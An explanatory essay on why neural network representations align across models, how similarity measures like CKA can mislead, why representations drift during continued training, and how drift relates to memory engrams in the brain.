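Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain some shared relations without assuming that models converge on reality. Language models arrange the months of the year in a circle, and so do *word embedding* models, which give each word one vector based only on how often it appears near other words. If the vectors are long enough, the inner product for words i and j is approximately

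log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

the same quantity as in Huh and colleagues' proof. Karkada and colleagues observed that for two months this value depends mainly on how far apart they are. January appears with February about as strongly as June does with July, once one allows for how common each word is. When a table of values has this symmetry around a cycle, its main patterns are waves. The strongest two are a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, and they place month number x at

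(cos(2πx/12), sin(2πx/12))

times a constant, which is a circle. Weaker, faster waves add ripples. Years of history have no such cycle, and the same reasoning gives an open curve for them. The predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal activations of a large language model.

The theory does not require texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by taking the co-occurrence table for 25,000 words of English Wikipedia, removing every entry for a pair of months, and computing vectors of 1,000 numbers from the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order (the test left out "May", which has other meanings), and their inner products closely matched the missing entries. The information came from other seasonal words, such as "ski", which appears more often with December than with August, and "beach", which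 appears more often with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The deletion has little effect because it removes only 12 × 12 entries, while every seasonal word in the vocabulary strengthens the seasonal pattern.

Two models trained on different texts could therefore share the circle because the texts have the same seasonal pattern. The missing-months test and the proofs cover only word embeddings, which cannot use context to tell the month of May from the verb. Nobody retrained a language model on text without the paired months.

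Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer a broader explanation. They suppose that each input has a few attributes out of a very large number, and that every model represents an input as a weighted sum of directions for its attributes. Inputs that share many attributes are then close together in every good model. The weights differ between models, so the exact distances differ too, which would explain why models agree more about which inputs are neighbours than about how far apart they are. In support, they report that two models' sparse autoencoder features often match better than their raw activations, and that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than rare ones.

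### What a high score implies about shared content

A high score means that two networks arrange the tested inputs similarly, apart from differences that the measure ignores. It can also mean that decoding from the two networks gives similar results. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that this holds on average when the Procrustes distance between suitably scaled activations is small.

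An average can conceal the loss of a single feature. Suppose a network's activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with a variance of 10 along one and 1 along the other, and the second direction distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A copy of the network without the second direction would have a CKA with the original of

10² / (10 · √(10² + 1²)) = 0.995

CKA squares the variances, so a direction with a tenth of another's variance counts for only a hundredth as much. The copy would therefore get an almost perfect score, even though no probe could detect harmful requests in it.

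Even perfect agreement between two networks' patterns does not determine what the patterns represent, as with the two-weight network's evenly spaced activations. Knowing which inputs produce a pattern may not be enough either. Suppose dogs produce a certain state in both networks, and foxes at dusk produce it too. The state might represent "dog" and misrepresent the foxes, or it might represent "dog, or fox at dusk" and always be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how activations vary together cannot solve it. The two networks would get the same score on either interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but rejects the Platonic account of why. Huh and colleagues' proof treats reality as a probability distribution over events.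 The paper objects that such a distribution is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

A low similarity score is weak evidence that two representations differ in content. Tripling one unit's activations changed the nearest neighbours of the car, the bus and the boat and lowered the CKA below that of every wrong pairing, but a refitted linear probe could still recover as much information as before.

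## Why representations drift when training continues

Networks often continue training after they have learned a task, either on more examples of it or on new tasks. Drift is possible because many sets of weights produce the same outputs, but this does not explain why further training would move a network from one set of weights to another with the same error. Researchers have proposed several causes, most of which involve some kind of noise.

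### What counts as drift

Van der Veldt and colleagues define a task as a group of inputs about which a system has to make decisions, such as a set of images to classify. Leaving out the nonlinearity, they write the activations of layer l as

h_l = h_{l−1} · w_l + ε

where w_l stands for the weights into the layer and ε for noise that averages out over time. Representational drift occurs when changes in the weights alter h_l for the same inputs, the outputs stay the same, and the alterations accumulate instead of reverting.

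This definition of drift excludes changes that come with forgetting, temporary fluctuations, and responses to changed inputs. It assumes that inputs and outputs are identical at both times, which is rarely true of an animal. Van der Veldt and colleagues therefore recommend measuring drift over long periods and at many points.

### Drift in a network with two weights

The two-weight network, y = a·b·x, is small enough that its drift can be calculated exactly. It starts with a = 0.5 and b = 2, and its input is always 1. The target at each step is 1 plus label noise, a new random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The network cannot predict the noise, so the best it can do is keep a·b at its starting value of 1.

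Let r be the output minus the target. With half the squared error as the quantity to reduce, and a step size of η, one step of gradient descent gives

a′ = a − η·r·b  and  b′ = b − η·r·a

Now square both and subtract:

a′² − b′² = a² − 2ηrab + η²r²b² − b² + 2ηrab − η²r²a²

The two terms that contain 2ηrab cancel, which leaves

a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

The equation is exact. Because r is squared, noise of either sign shrinks the gap between a² and b². As long as a·b stays near 1, r² averages about 1. With η = 0.01, a typical step therefore shrinks the gap by one part in 10,000, and 10,000 steps multiply it by about e⁻¹, or 0.37.

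The gap starts at 0.25 − 4 = −3.75, so after 10,000 steps it is about −1.38. Training also keeps a·b close to 1, because any departure raises the average error and later steps correct it. Substituting a = 1/b gives b² − 1/b² = 1.38, so b is about 1.38 as well (the match is a coincidence) and a is about 0.72. The same calculation gives the later rows of this table, which leaves out the short-term fluctuations:

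| Steps | b | a | Output with the current a | Output with the old a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 20,000 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.50 |

The network performs equally well throughout, but applying the saved readout of 0.5 to the hidden unit after 10,000 steps would give 0.69 instead of 1. The old probe for "greater than 1" would be positive only for inputs above 1.45, although the hidden activations would still be evenly spaced.

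The example also contains noise of the kind the definition excludes. The product a·b typically strays from 1 by 0.1 to 0.15 but keeps returning, whereas the decline in b does not reverse.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves a general version for small step sizes, which holds for any two weights that can be rescaled against each other without changing the loss. The gap between their squares shrinks at a rate proportional to how much the slope of the loss varies from example to example. Averaging over a batch of S examples makes the gap shrink S times more slowly. If the slope is the same for every example, the gap stays constant. If the noise comes from random numbers added directly to the weights, the gap follows a random walk and spreads without limit. The source of the noise therefore determines whether this network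 drifts in a particular direction.

Under label noise, the drift ends at a = b = 1, because one hidden unit can only change scale or sign. A wider linear layer can also rotate its activations, and rotation has no natural end point.

### Random movement among equally good solutions

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) studies a linear network that reproduces its input through a hidden layer at least as wide as the input. The network is trained on one example at a time, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty prevents the hidden representation from stretching but allows it to rotate, so the best solutions form a continuous set.

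They split each training step into movement away from this set and movement along it. Movement away from the set raises the average error, and later steps pull the weights back, so it stays bounded. Later steps don't correct movement along the set, so it accumulates as a random walk. The walk is slow because a single example's gradient has a component along the set only when noise has moved the weights off it, and that component grows with their distance from the set.

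Movement along the set rotates all the hidden activations together, so the distances and inner products between them stay the same, apart from small fluctuations that average out. The theory also predicts that the network's representation of a frequent input will drift more slowly than that of a rare one, which agrees with recordings from mice exposed to familiar smells.

Drift is less likely to preserve the relations between activations when nothing keeps the weights small. Braun and colleagues simulated random walks through the solutions of a two-layer linear network. A linear decoder fitted at the start quickly became inaccurate, although the network's outputs had not changed. The inner products between activations stayed fixed when the walk kept to the smallest-weight solutions, as their proof about those solutions implies, but fluctuated unpredictably when the walk was less restricted.

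The network copes with drift because its later layers keep training too. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (2024) modelled training with a little random noise and found that the readout weights continuously realigned with the changing hidden layer, which kept performance stable. When the experimenters froze the readout and let the hidden weights drift without an error signal, performance fell considerably. Because this removed error correction from both layers at once, the result shows that some error correction must continue, but not that it must happen in the readout.

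### Drift towards sparser activity

Solutions with the same error can differ in how steeply the error rises around them. For the two-weight network, this steepness is a² + b². Label noise moves the network to a flatter region, so the steepness falls from 4.25 to about 2.43 in the first 10,000 steps and approaches its minimum of 2.

*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024) explains this tendency with the error function (xy)². The error is zero all along the x-axis, which is the floor of a valley whose sides become steeper as x grows. Suppose the weights are at x = 3 and noise moves y from 0 to 0.1. The slopes are then 2xy² = 0.06 for x and 2x²y = 1.8 for y, so gradient descent mostly moves y back towards zero but also lowers x slightly. The slope for x would still be 0.06 if the noise had moved y to −0.1, so noise in either direction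 moves the weights towards the flatter end of the valley. This is called *implicit regularization* because it favours some solutions without an explicit penalty.

In a network with ReLU units, the loss can be flat because some units are inactive. A unit that stays below its threshold for every input has no effect on the output, so small changes to its weights make no difference. Ratzon and colleagues trained a network to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor, adding random noise to each weight update. The error quickly levelled off. Over a much longer period, the share of active units slowly fell, while those still active became more informative about the animal's position.

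Ratzon and colleagues distinguish three overlapping phases. The network first learns the task, then drifts in a consistent direction towards sparser activity, and finally wanders, with overall sparsity constant but each unit's role still changing. Under directed drift, statistics such as the share of active units should keep changing long after performance settles, whereas under a purely random walk they should stay roughly constant. Ratzon and colleagues also found that the number of active cells declined in rodent recordings from four laboratories. Representations can keep changing in language models too. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found that the neurons carrying 169 Python constructs were still changing at the last checkpoint.

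The directed phase appeared in nearly all of 1,151 simulations with different tasks, learning rules and types of noise. Ordinary gradient descent without noise produced no change after the error levelled off. With label noise, fewer units fell completely silent than with noise in the updates, although activity still became sparser. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that drift could therefore help identify a network's learning rule. They caution that the link between flatness and sparsity applies to networks with a single hidden layer and to these two types of noise. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* (2022) similarly compared several types of noise in image networks and found that randomly switching off whole units during training produced the drift most like that in the mouse visual cortex.

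### When robust solutions are simply more common

Sparse activity could also arise without any preference for flat regions. In *Stability through plasticity*, Natrajan and Fitzgerald (2025) modelled drift as a random walk through all the sets of weights that give exactly the right output, and argued that most of these sets produce sparse activity.

A neuron in their model adds up its weighted inputs to get a current. Its output is 0 if the current is below 0, equal to the current between 0 and 5, and 5 for anything higher. They call a neuron *engaged* when its current is between 0 and 5, because a small change in current alters its output only in that range.

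Suppose the outputs of two neurons must add up to 4. If both neurons are active, their currents can be 2 and 2, 1 and 3, or any other positive pair that adds up to 4. Plotted on a graph, these pairs form a line about 5.7 units long. One neuron can also be silent, with any current below 0, while the other has a current of exactly 4. If the limit on the size of the weights allows currents down to −20, this adds two lines with a total length of 40. A random walk that spends equal time on each unit of length will then have a silent neuron about 88% of the time. If currents can go down only to −1, the figure is 26%.

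Natrajan and Fitzgerald's main simulation had 15 input neurons, 12 drifting neurons, eight input patterns and one output with fixed readout weights. The share of engaged neurons fell early in the walk and stayed low, although which neurons were engaged kept changing. When they added random noise to the weights, the output error was smaller after drift than before, because silent neurons transmit none of the noise. In the two-neuron example, if both currents receive independent noise of the same size, the error variance with currents of 4 and −10 is half of what it is with 2 and 2, since the neuron at −10 is silent.

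This robustness makes new learning harder, because gradient descent has no slope to follow when a neuron does not respond to small changes. In the model, networks that started with larger weights had fewer engaged neurons and so could learn fewer associations. Natrajan and Fitzgerald propose a step called *allocation*, which adjusts the weights before each new item so that the neurons are engaged for that item. Drift can then make the new memory sparse and robust. With allocation before each item and drift afterwards, the network stored as many associations as it had input neurons. In a further test, where gradient descent acted directly on the weights, new learning also damaged older associations less if the network had drifted between learning sessions.

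The argument shows how drift could help memory in a favourable setting. The random walk never leaves the set of perfect solutions, so the model omits the errors that real noise would cause and their correction. The network must have at least as many input neurons as memories. Natrajan and Fitzgerald acknowledge that allocating a memory without disturbing others would also require information about every input, including future ones.

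The size of the weights can distinguish Natrajan and Fitzgerald's explanation from implicit regularization. In their main simulation, the weights grew until they reached the limit, because a space with many dimensions has most of its volume near its outer edge. Label noise in the two-weight network instead reduces a² + b². Their main prediction is that the currents into silent neurons should wander far below the threshold. They also predict that drift will slow over time, even if the random changes to the weights do not, because fewer neurons remain engaged.

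### Inputs that the task ignores

Information that a network has learned to disregard can also change how it represents the information it needs. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, first shows this for Oja's rule, a learning rule that makes a one-layer network keep the m directions in which its n inputs vary most and discard the rest. Split an input into the part the network keeps, x₁, and the part it discards, x₂. Once the network has learned the right directions, its next update is

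ΔW = η W x₁ x₂ᵀ

The update is zero if either part is missing. If both are present, the ignored part nudges the weights off the set of solutions, and over many such nudges the network's outputs slowly rotate. When the kept directions all have a variance of 1 and the ignored ones a much smaller variance λ, the rate of drift is approximately

η³ λ² (m − 1)(n − m) / 8

Doubling λ makes drift four times faster, and halving the step size makes it eight times slower. Noise in the weights contributes a different term, ησ²(m − 1)/4, where σ sets the noise strength.

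The two terms depend differently on the width of the output layer. A wider layer has more directions to rotate in, so weight noise always makes it drift faster. But a wider layer also ignores less of the input, which affects the other term. With 20 inputs, that term's factor (m − 1)(n − m) is 18 for two outputs, 90 for ten and 0 for twenty. Pashakhanloo tested this on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 20 numbers each. The drift rate rose with the number of outputs and then fell to zero, but with enough added weight noise it rose steadily. An experimenter could therefore tell the two causes apart by comparing layers of different widths.

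The exact formulas differ between networks. In a supervised two-layer network, for example, some drift remains even when the ignored inputs have no variance. The derivations cover only linear networks with small step sizes, but a simulated nonlinear network that tracked position on a ring behaved similarly. Its hidden units changed which positions they responded to, and did so faster when the irrelevant inputs varied more, while the inner products between activations stayed stable.

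Van der Veldt and colleagues cite Pashakhanloo's work as a sign that learning additional tasks speeds up drift. In Pashakhanloo's experiments, however, the irrelevant inputs arrived together with the relevant ones, not in a separate context.

### Learning new tasks while keeping old ones

Van der Veldt and colleagues describe two ways that learning a new task can change an old representation. The network may change its weights only in directions that don't affect its performance on the old task. Or the new learning may damage that performance, and further practice may then repair it. The repaired weights may differ from the original ones, so the representation can move a little further with each repair. The researchers expect methods that freeze weights or penalise changes to them to prevent drift, and methods that rehearse old tasks or preserve old outputs to allow it.

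*Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, by Yikai Si and Shanshan Qin, tests this prediction. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on 100 kinds of object, divided into 20 tasks of five classes each. After every task, they recorded its activations for the same held-out images from the first task. They compared four ways of training, with ten networks for each:

- *Naive training* uses only the current task.
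- *Elastic weight consolidation* adds a penalty of (λ/2) Σ F_k(θ_k − θ\*_k)² for each earlier task, where θ\*_k is the value of weight k after that task and F_k estimates how much the task depends on it.
- *Distillation* copies the network before each new task and trains the network to keep the copy's outputs for the old classes.
- *Replay* mixes in stored examples from earlier tasks, 300 per class.

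With naive training, the network learned each new task but quickly got worse at earlier ones, so the changes in its activations don't count as drift. Elastic weight consolidation kept the activations almost fixed, but the network learned later tasks poorly. Replay retained the old tasks best while still learning new ones, and the activations for the first task changed a little more with each later task. Distillation was intermediate in both retention and drift. With the methods that allowed drift, later layers changed faster than earlier ones.

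Si and Qin also trained recurrent networks with 256 hidden units on 18 cognitive tasks, such as reporting the direction of a stimulus. With naive training, accuracy on most earlier tasks fell to near chance. With replay, it was at least 95% in almost every test, but the hidden activity behind the correct answers still changed considerably. Between checkpoints 17 tasks apart, the correlation fell to 0.59 for the full trajectories of activity in a trial, 0.63 for each unit's average activity, and 0.43 for the time course of individual units. The units' average activity therefore changed less than the timing of their activity within a trial.

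Relations between activation patterns changed less than the patterns themselves. In the last three of the image network's four stages, the CKA between similarity matrices was 0.87 to 0.97 from one checkpoint to the next and still 0.68 to 0.80 after 19 more tasks, while correlations between the individual patterns fell substantially. In the first stage, CKA was only about 0.64 even between neighbouring checkpoints. A pure rotation would have kept CKA at 1, so some of the relations changed too. Since all the test images came from five classes, a high CKA may mainly mean that the classes stayed in separate groups, even if the relations between images within each group changed.

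In another experiment, Si and Qin trained with replay and added a penalty for changes to the first task's activations in the last two stages. A stronger penalty reduced drift and left accuracy on the first task unchanged, but it lowered accuracy on new tasks. Drift may help a network stay able to learn, or it may be a side effect of the changes to shared weights that new learning requires. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the penalty restricts the weights as well as the drift. A cleaner test would vary drift while keeping retention, new learning and the distance the weights move the same.

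The comparison of the four methods has the same weakness, since Si and Qin did not match the methods on any of these measures. They set the penalty in elastic weight consolidation so high that the method serves as an example of a frozen network rather than a fair competitor. Elastic weight consolidation and distillation did not work reliably in the recurrent networks, so the ranking of methods by drift may not hold there. All the networks learned the tasks in the same order. The image networks were also given the task each test image belonged to and chose among only five classes. A network choosing among all 100 might drift differently.

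Si and Qin accept that a different kind of anchor might suppress drift while interfering less with new learning. One possibility is to penalise changes in the inner products between activations, which would leave the patterns free to rotate.

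## Drift and memory traces in the brain

Neuroscientists have two main kinds of evidence about how brains store memories, and the two seem to conflict. In some experiments, researchers tag the neurons that are active during an experience and make them fire again later, and the animal behaves as if it remembers. In others, they record the same neurons for weeks and find that the cells responding to a familiar place or smell keep changing. The Transmitter's *What makes memories last* sets out the two extreme conclusions. One is that learning changes particular synapses (the connections between neurons), and that these changes can last as long as the memory does. The other is that the memory lies in firing patterns across a changing population of neurons, and that the particular cells don't matter.

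### Tagging cells and making them fire again

The best-known engram experiment is Liu, Ramirez and colleagues' *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall* (2012). It used c-fos, a gene that switches on in neurons that have recently been active. In specially bred mice, c-fos activity also switched on a second gene, which a virus had carried into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The second gene produces a protein that makes a neuron fire when exposed to blue light. Doxycycline blocks the link between the two genes, so the experimenters could choose when to tag cells by taking the mice off the drug.

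Twelve mice first spent five days in box A, where the light had almost no effect on them. After two days without the drug, they received electric shocks in box B, and the cells active at the time were tagged. They then went back on the drug and returned to box A. Mice freeze when they are afraid, and these mice froze about 15% of the time with the light on, significantly more than with it off. Shortening the drug-free period to one day, which tagged fewer irrelevant cells, raised freezing to about 25%. Stimulating both sides of the brain instead of one raised it to about 35%. Mice typically freeze about 60% of the time in a box where they have had shocks.

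Mice that went through the same procedure without shocks had a similar share of tagged cells but did not freeze in response to the light. Mice whose tagged cells lacked the light-sensitive protein did not freeze either. In another group, the experimenters tagged the cells active in a harmless box C, then turned tagging off and gave the shocks in box B. Light did not make these mice freeze, so the effect depended on which cells fired.

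This does not show that the tagged cells store the fear. *The search for a hippocampal engram* uses the retina as a counterexample. If an experimenter could stimulate a mouse's retina exactly as box B had, the mouse would probably see the box and freeze, but nobody would conclude that the retina stores the fear. Liu and colleagues themselves think the tagged cells represent the box, and the link to the shock forms in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The entity cells in language models may likewise give access to facts stored elsewhere.

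A newer method tags cells over shorter periods. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* reports that reactivating cells tagged during the shock, or while the mouse was freezing, caused freezing the next day. Reactivating cells tagged before the shock, or while the mouse was not freezing, did not cause freezing, although a similar number of cells had been tagged.

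### Memories that cues no longer evoke

If a drug stops neurons from making new proteins just after learning, the animal later seems to have forgotten. Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at MIT tested whether the memory was gone. MIT News reported in *MIT neuroscientists build case for new theory of memory formation* that mice given such a drug after a shock did not react when they returned to the box where they had been shocked. The mice froze, however, when light activated the tagged cells in a different box. In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues found that activating the cells still made mice freeze eight days after learning. They call an engram *silent* when direct stimulation can activate it but natural cues can't.

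Normal engram cells develop stronger synapses and more dendritic spines, the small protrusions that carry many of a neuron's synapses. Silent engram cells lack both changes, but their connections to engram cells in other regions survive. Inactivating the connections to downstream engram cells prevented recall by light, but inactivating the upstream connections did not. Weak light produced only partial recall. When Roy and colleagues made the cells produce more PAK1, a protein that increases the number of spines, the mice again froze in the shock box, as strongly as mice that had never had the drug.

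Tonegawa concludes that the pattern of connections stores a memory and that the later strengthening of synapses mainly helps natural cues reach it. The two-fact memory W = [ 1, 2 ; 2, −1 ] shows how this could work. Halving every weight gives [ 0.5, 1 ; 1, −0.5 ]. The Space Needle's key, (1, 0), now returns (0.5, 1), which scores 2.5 for Seattle and 0 for Paris. The answer is still right, but if the next stage responds only to scores above 4, the memory is silent. Doubling the activity in the key, as strong light might do, brings Seattle's score back to 5.

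The results are good evidence that a memory can last without showing up in the activity that natural cues produce. They are weaker evidence for a distinction between connections and their strengths, because a missing connection is the same as one with strength zero. They suggest that a memory can survive without the extra strengthening, but not that synaptic weights are irrelevant. *What is memory?* proposes that the new connections persist at ordinary strength. The experimenter also supplies part of the information by using light to switch on the tagged cells, so the brain only needs to have kept the connections that lead from them. Sheena Josselyn, a memory researcher at the University of Toronto who was not involved in the work, called the findings controversial.

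Engrams also change without drugs. MIT News describes another study by Tonegawa's group in which engram cells in the prefrontal cortex were silent for about two weeks and then became active, while those in the hippocampus slowly went silent. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* similarly reports that engram cells in the dentate gyrus gain spines quickly and lose them within two weeks, whereas those in the prefrontal cortex gain them more gradually and keep them for at least two weeks. Ordinary forgetting may resemble the drug's effect. According to *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression*, mice that had forgotten an object after two weeks had fewer and smaller spines on the engram cells for it.

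### Recordings over days and weeks

Some of the clearest evidence of drift comes from place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. In *Long-term dynamics of CA1 hippocampal place codes*, Ziv, Burns and colleagues (2013) followed thousands of neurons while mice ran back and forth on a familiar track, in ten sessions over 45 days. The sets of cells that represented the track on any two days overlapped by only 15% to 25%, but the cells in the overlap still fired at the same places, so the main change was in which cells took part. In *Hippocampal ensemble dynamics timestamp events in long-term memory*, Rubin, Geva and colleagues recorded from mice on two familiar tracks over 15 days. The cells representing each track kept changing, but hippocampal activity still differed between the two.

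Neural activity can also change extensively in the parietal cortex, which helps guide movement through space. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, recorded there for a month while mice used a visual cue to decide whether to turn left or right in a virtual maze. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019), in *Causes and consequences of representational drift*, note that the mice chose correctly more than 90% of the time for weeks, while the task-related activity changed almost entirely. Cells usually joined or left the group representing the task by becoming more or less active, and less often came to respond to something else. Stable information could still be read from the whole population for more than a week.

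Responses in the olfactory cortex also drift. The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain* describes a 2021 study that recorded from this area for 32 days while mice smelled the same odours. The recorded cells as a group always showed which odour was present, but which cells produced that response changed. Some other areas seem much more stable. In monkeys, neurons that respond to faces kept the same responses for up to a year. Neurons in the rat motor cortex were also stable for long periods, although other researchers have reported drift in the motor cortex of monkeys and mice.

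### Whether the drift is real

Early reports of drift met with suspicion because recording errors can look like drift. An electrode may slip and pick up a different cell, or an experimenter may mistake one cell for its neighbour in images taken on different days. Before a meeting of about 100 neuroscientists, only five voted that drift was largely an artefact or a result of poor statistics, and none still thought so at the end.

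Unnoticed changes in behaviour are harder to exclude as a cause of apparent drift. In a study of freely flying bats, gradual changes in flight path fully explained apparent drift in the hippocampus. This matters because drift also seems large in the mouse hippocampus. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (Haimerl and Machens, 2025) cites the bat study and work by Sadeh and Clopath, who emphasised changes in behaviour as a cause of apparent drift in the mouse visual cortex.

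Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) controlled behaviour unusually closely in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*. A robot arm held a microscope over each mouse's brain and kept the animal on a fixed path through a figure-8 maze. The arm also recorded the mouse's position, speed and acceleration, and the force the mouse applied. Six mice completed 13 or 14 sessions each over 47 days, and the microscope recorded more than 110,000 different neurons in four areas of the cortex.

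To measure drift, Peters and colleagues correlated the population's activity at each place in the maze between sessions. The average correlation was 0.47 for neighbouring sessions and 0.12 for those furthest apart. It followed the curve

correlation = 0.505 · e^(−t / 9.5)

where t is the number of sessions between the two recordings. Sessions were about 3.5 days apart, so the correlation dropped to 37% of its starting value in about 33 days. After Peters and colleagues statistically removed the effect of the recorded behaviour, the 9.5 became 11.4, so drift was only slightly slower. Neural activity also changed at a similar rate throughout the maze, whereas behaviour changed much more in some places than in others.

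This is strong evidence that the measured behaviour was not the main cause, but it doesn't exclude unmeasured differences, such as how alert the mouse was. The task also changed after session 10, when the reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right. The researchers could match only about half of the cells between any two sessions.

### Coordinated drift and stable geometry

All four areas drifted at nearly the same rate, and they also seemed to drift together. Peters and colleagues fitted a separate curve to each area and measured how much more or less similar activity in each pair of sessions was than the curve predicted. These deviations had an average correlation of 0.66 between areas, and 0.49 after the researchers removed behavioural effects and left out the first three sessions. The areas may share a cause of drift or adjust to one another. But a session with slightly blurred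 or misaligned images would also lower the similarity in every area, and neither control removes that effect.

Relations between activity patterns hardly changed. For each session, Peters and colleagues measured how similar the activity was between each pair of 36 places in the maze. These similarities had an average correlation of 0.96 between sessions, and 0.94 between the sessions furthest apart. The researchers then looked for the rotation or reflection that best turned one session's patterns into another's. This transformation raised the average correlation between patterns from 0.33 to 0.98, compared with 0.50 when they scrambled the places. This is consistent with a rotation, but it adds little to the first result, because if two sets of patterns have the same inner products, some rotation or reflection will turn one into the other.

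Nor does a stable geometry show that the brain has retained anything. Suppose three cells each respond to two neighbouring places on a track, and every cell switches to a different pair of places overnight:

| Place | Cells A, B, C on day 1 | Cells A, B, C on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) |

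On both days, the inner product is 1 for neighbouring places and 0 for places further apart. This geometry would be the same even if the brain had assigned the cells afresh on day 2, with no memory of day 1, because the track is the same. Scrambling the places doesn't rule this out, since it also destroys the similarity between neighbours. A better test would use relations that an animal can only have learned, such as one between two unlike smells that both predicted food.

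### Drift with fixed synapses

Most explanations of drift assume that synapses change, whether through continued learning or at random. Haimerl and Machens show that it could also happen with fixed synapses if neurons become more or less excitable, meaning easier or harder to set off. Their model network keeps a running reconstruction, y, of its input, x. Neuron n fires when

Dₙ · (x − y) > Tₙ

where Dₙ is the neuron's fixed set of weights and Tₙ its threshold. Each spike adds Dₙ to the reconstruction. This reduces the remaining error and so makes neurons with similar weights less likely to fire. If one neuron's threshold rises, its neighbours therefore have to do more of the work.

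For example, suppose that six neurons have weights pointing in directions 60° apart, and that the network reproduces each input by combining the two nearest working neurons. The table shows how strongly the neuron at 0° must fire for inputs from different directions:

| Direction of input | All neurons working | Neuron at 60° silent |
|---|---|---|
| −30° | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.58 | 1.15 |
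| 60° | 0 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.58 |

The neuron's preferred direction has moved from 0° to 30°, although its weights and the network's output are the same. For example, when the input is at 60°, equal firing by the neurons at 0° and 120° adds up to exactly what the silent neuron used to contribute. The later stage that reads the network needs no adjustment, but an observer who relied on the neuron's old preference would be off by 30°.

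Haimerl and Machens built a larger version with 2,592 neurons that encoded small images, and let the thresholds vary slightly from day to day. Neurons joined and left the active population, and their preferences shifted by amounts similar to those in published recordings. A decoder trained on the first day became much less accurate. A decoder trained on many days recovered much of the lost accuracy, because its weights had been fitted to work under many thresholds.

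The model predicts that neurons' preferences can shift only by a limited amount if synapses stay fixed, but by any amount eventually if synapses change. Existing recordings show limited shifts, but in Haimerl and Machens's simulation, changing synapses also produced limited shifts at first, so recordings would have to be long enough to tell the two apart. Real synapses do change, and Rule and colleagues cite an estimate that all the dendritic spines in the hippocampus turn over within several weeks. Excitability may explain part of the drift, even though synapses are changing too.

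### Stable synapses or stable structure

Spine turnover is a problem for the view that particular synapses hold a memory for life. A memory that outlasts its original spines must depend on replacements with the same connections, or on synapses elsewhere. The shift from hippocampal to prefrontal engrams is one way a memory could come to depend on synapses elsewhere.

Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025) argue in *Statistical learning and representational drift* that the similarities among activity patterns persist while the patterns themselves change. In the auditory cortex of 12 mice, individual neurons changed their responses to 15 tones, but the similarities between the population's responses to the tones stayed largely the same. Eppler and colleagues suggest that the brain keeps relearning the regularities of its surroundings, which would stop random synaptic changes from destroying these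 similarities. Their account explains how different patterns could produce the same perception, but not how they produce the same action. If the pattern for box B rotates while the connections to the amygdala stay the same, the amygdala receives a different signal. Rule and colleagues propose that brain areas adjust to one another when the signals they receive differ from those they expect, but they say that researchers do not yet know whether such error signals exist.

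The philosopher Sarah Robins thinks the conflict is smaller than it looks. Her *Fixed Engrams and Reconsolidation* (2018) describes how neuroscientists who see memory as a continuous process came to reject the fixed engram, with one calling for "the demise of the fixed trace". *Stable Engrams and Neural Dynamics* (2022) argues that changing neural activity gives no reason to abandon engrams and at most requires a different account of how the brain implements them.

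This is persuasive if an engram is any lasting physical change that supports recall, since the change could involve different cells at different times. It does not justify the stronger claim that one fixed set of synapses holds each memory.

The experiments are also easier to reconcile than the theories, because they test different things. Recordings of drift show which cells respond to a cue, while engram experiments bypass the cue and activate the original cells directly. In the two-fact memory, the Space Needle's key might change from (1, 0) as earlier stages change, but the old matrix would still return Seattle if someone supplied (1, 0) directly. Using light to activate tagged cells in a mouse does much the same. The old cells could therefore still evoke a memory after natural cues had begun to activate different ones. To test this, researchers would have to tag cells, follow their drift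 for weeks, and then compare the effects of stimulating the old cells and the cells now in use. Liu and colleagues' tags lasted at least five days but had disappeared by day 30.

### How far artificial networks are a guide

In brains, as in artificial networks, relations among activity patterns can persist when the patterns themselves change, and a decoder fitted to earlier activity can fail even though the information is still there. But nobody can read the weights in a mouse's brain, so a shift in activity could come from altered synapses, altered excitability, an unrecorded input or a change in behaviour. The categories also don't quite match, because training an artificial network adjusts its thresholds too, so what Haimerl and Machens call drift without synaptic change would count there as a change of weights.

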